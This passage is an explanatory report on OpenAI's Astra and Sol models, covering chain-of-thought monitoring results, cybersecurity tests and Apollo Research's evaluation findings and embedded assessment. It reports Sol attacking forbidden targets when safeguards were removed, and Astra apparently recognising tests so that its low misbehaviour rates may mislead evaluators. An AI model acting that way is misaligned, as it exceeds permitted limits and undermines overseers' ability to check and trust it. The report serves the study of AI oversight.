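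OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and some of the evidence depends on monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. The monitor relied partly on the models' chains of thought, which had become less informative. The same difference would appear if both models misbehaved equally often but the monitor's recall on Astra were 47% of its recall on Sol.

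That is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also did better on tests where misbehaviour would show in its actions. On very difficult cybersecurity problems, Sol without its usual safeguards made a substantial attack on a forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra made none. But Astra may also have recognised some tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

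OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that the requirements for crossing a first capability threshold focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They link the proposal to their finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If that finding holds, monitorability could keep falling even if every developer kept monitors out of the reward.

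According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo, will test the claims that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions.
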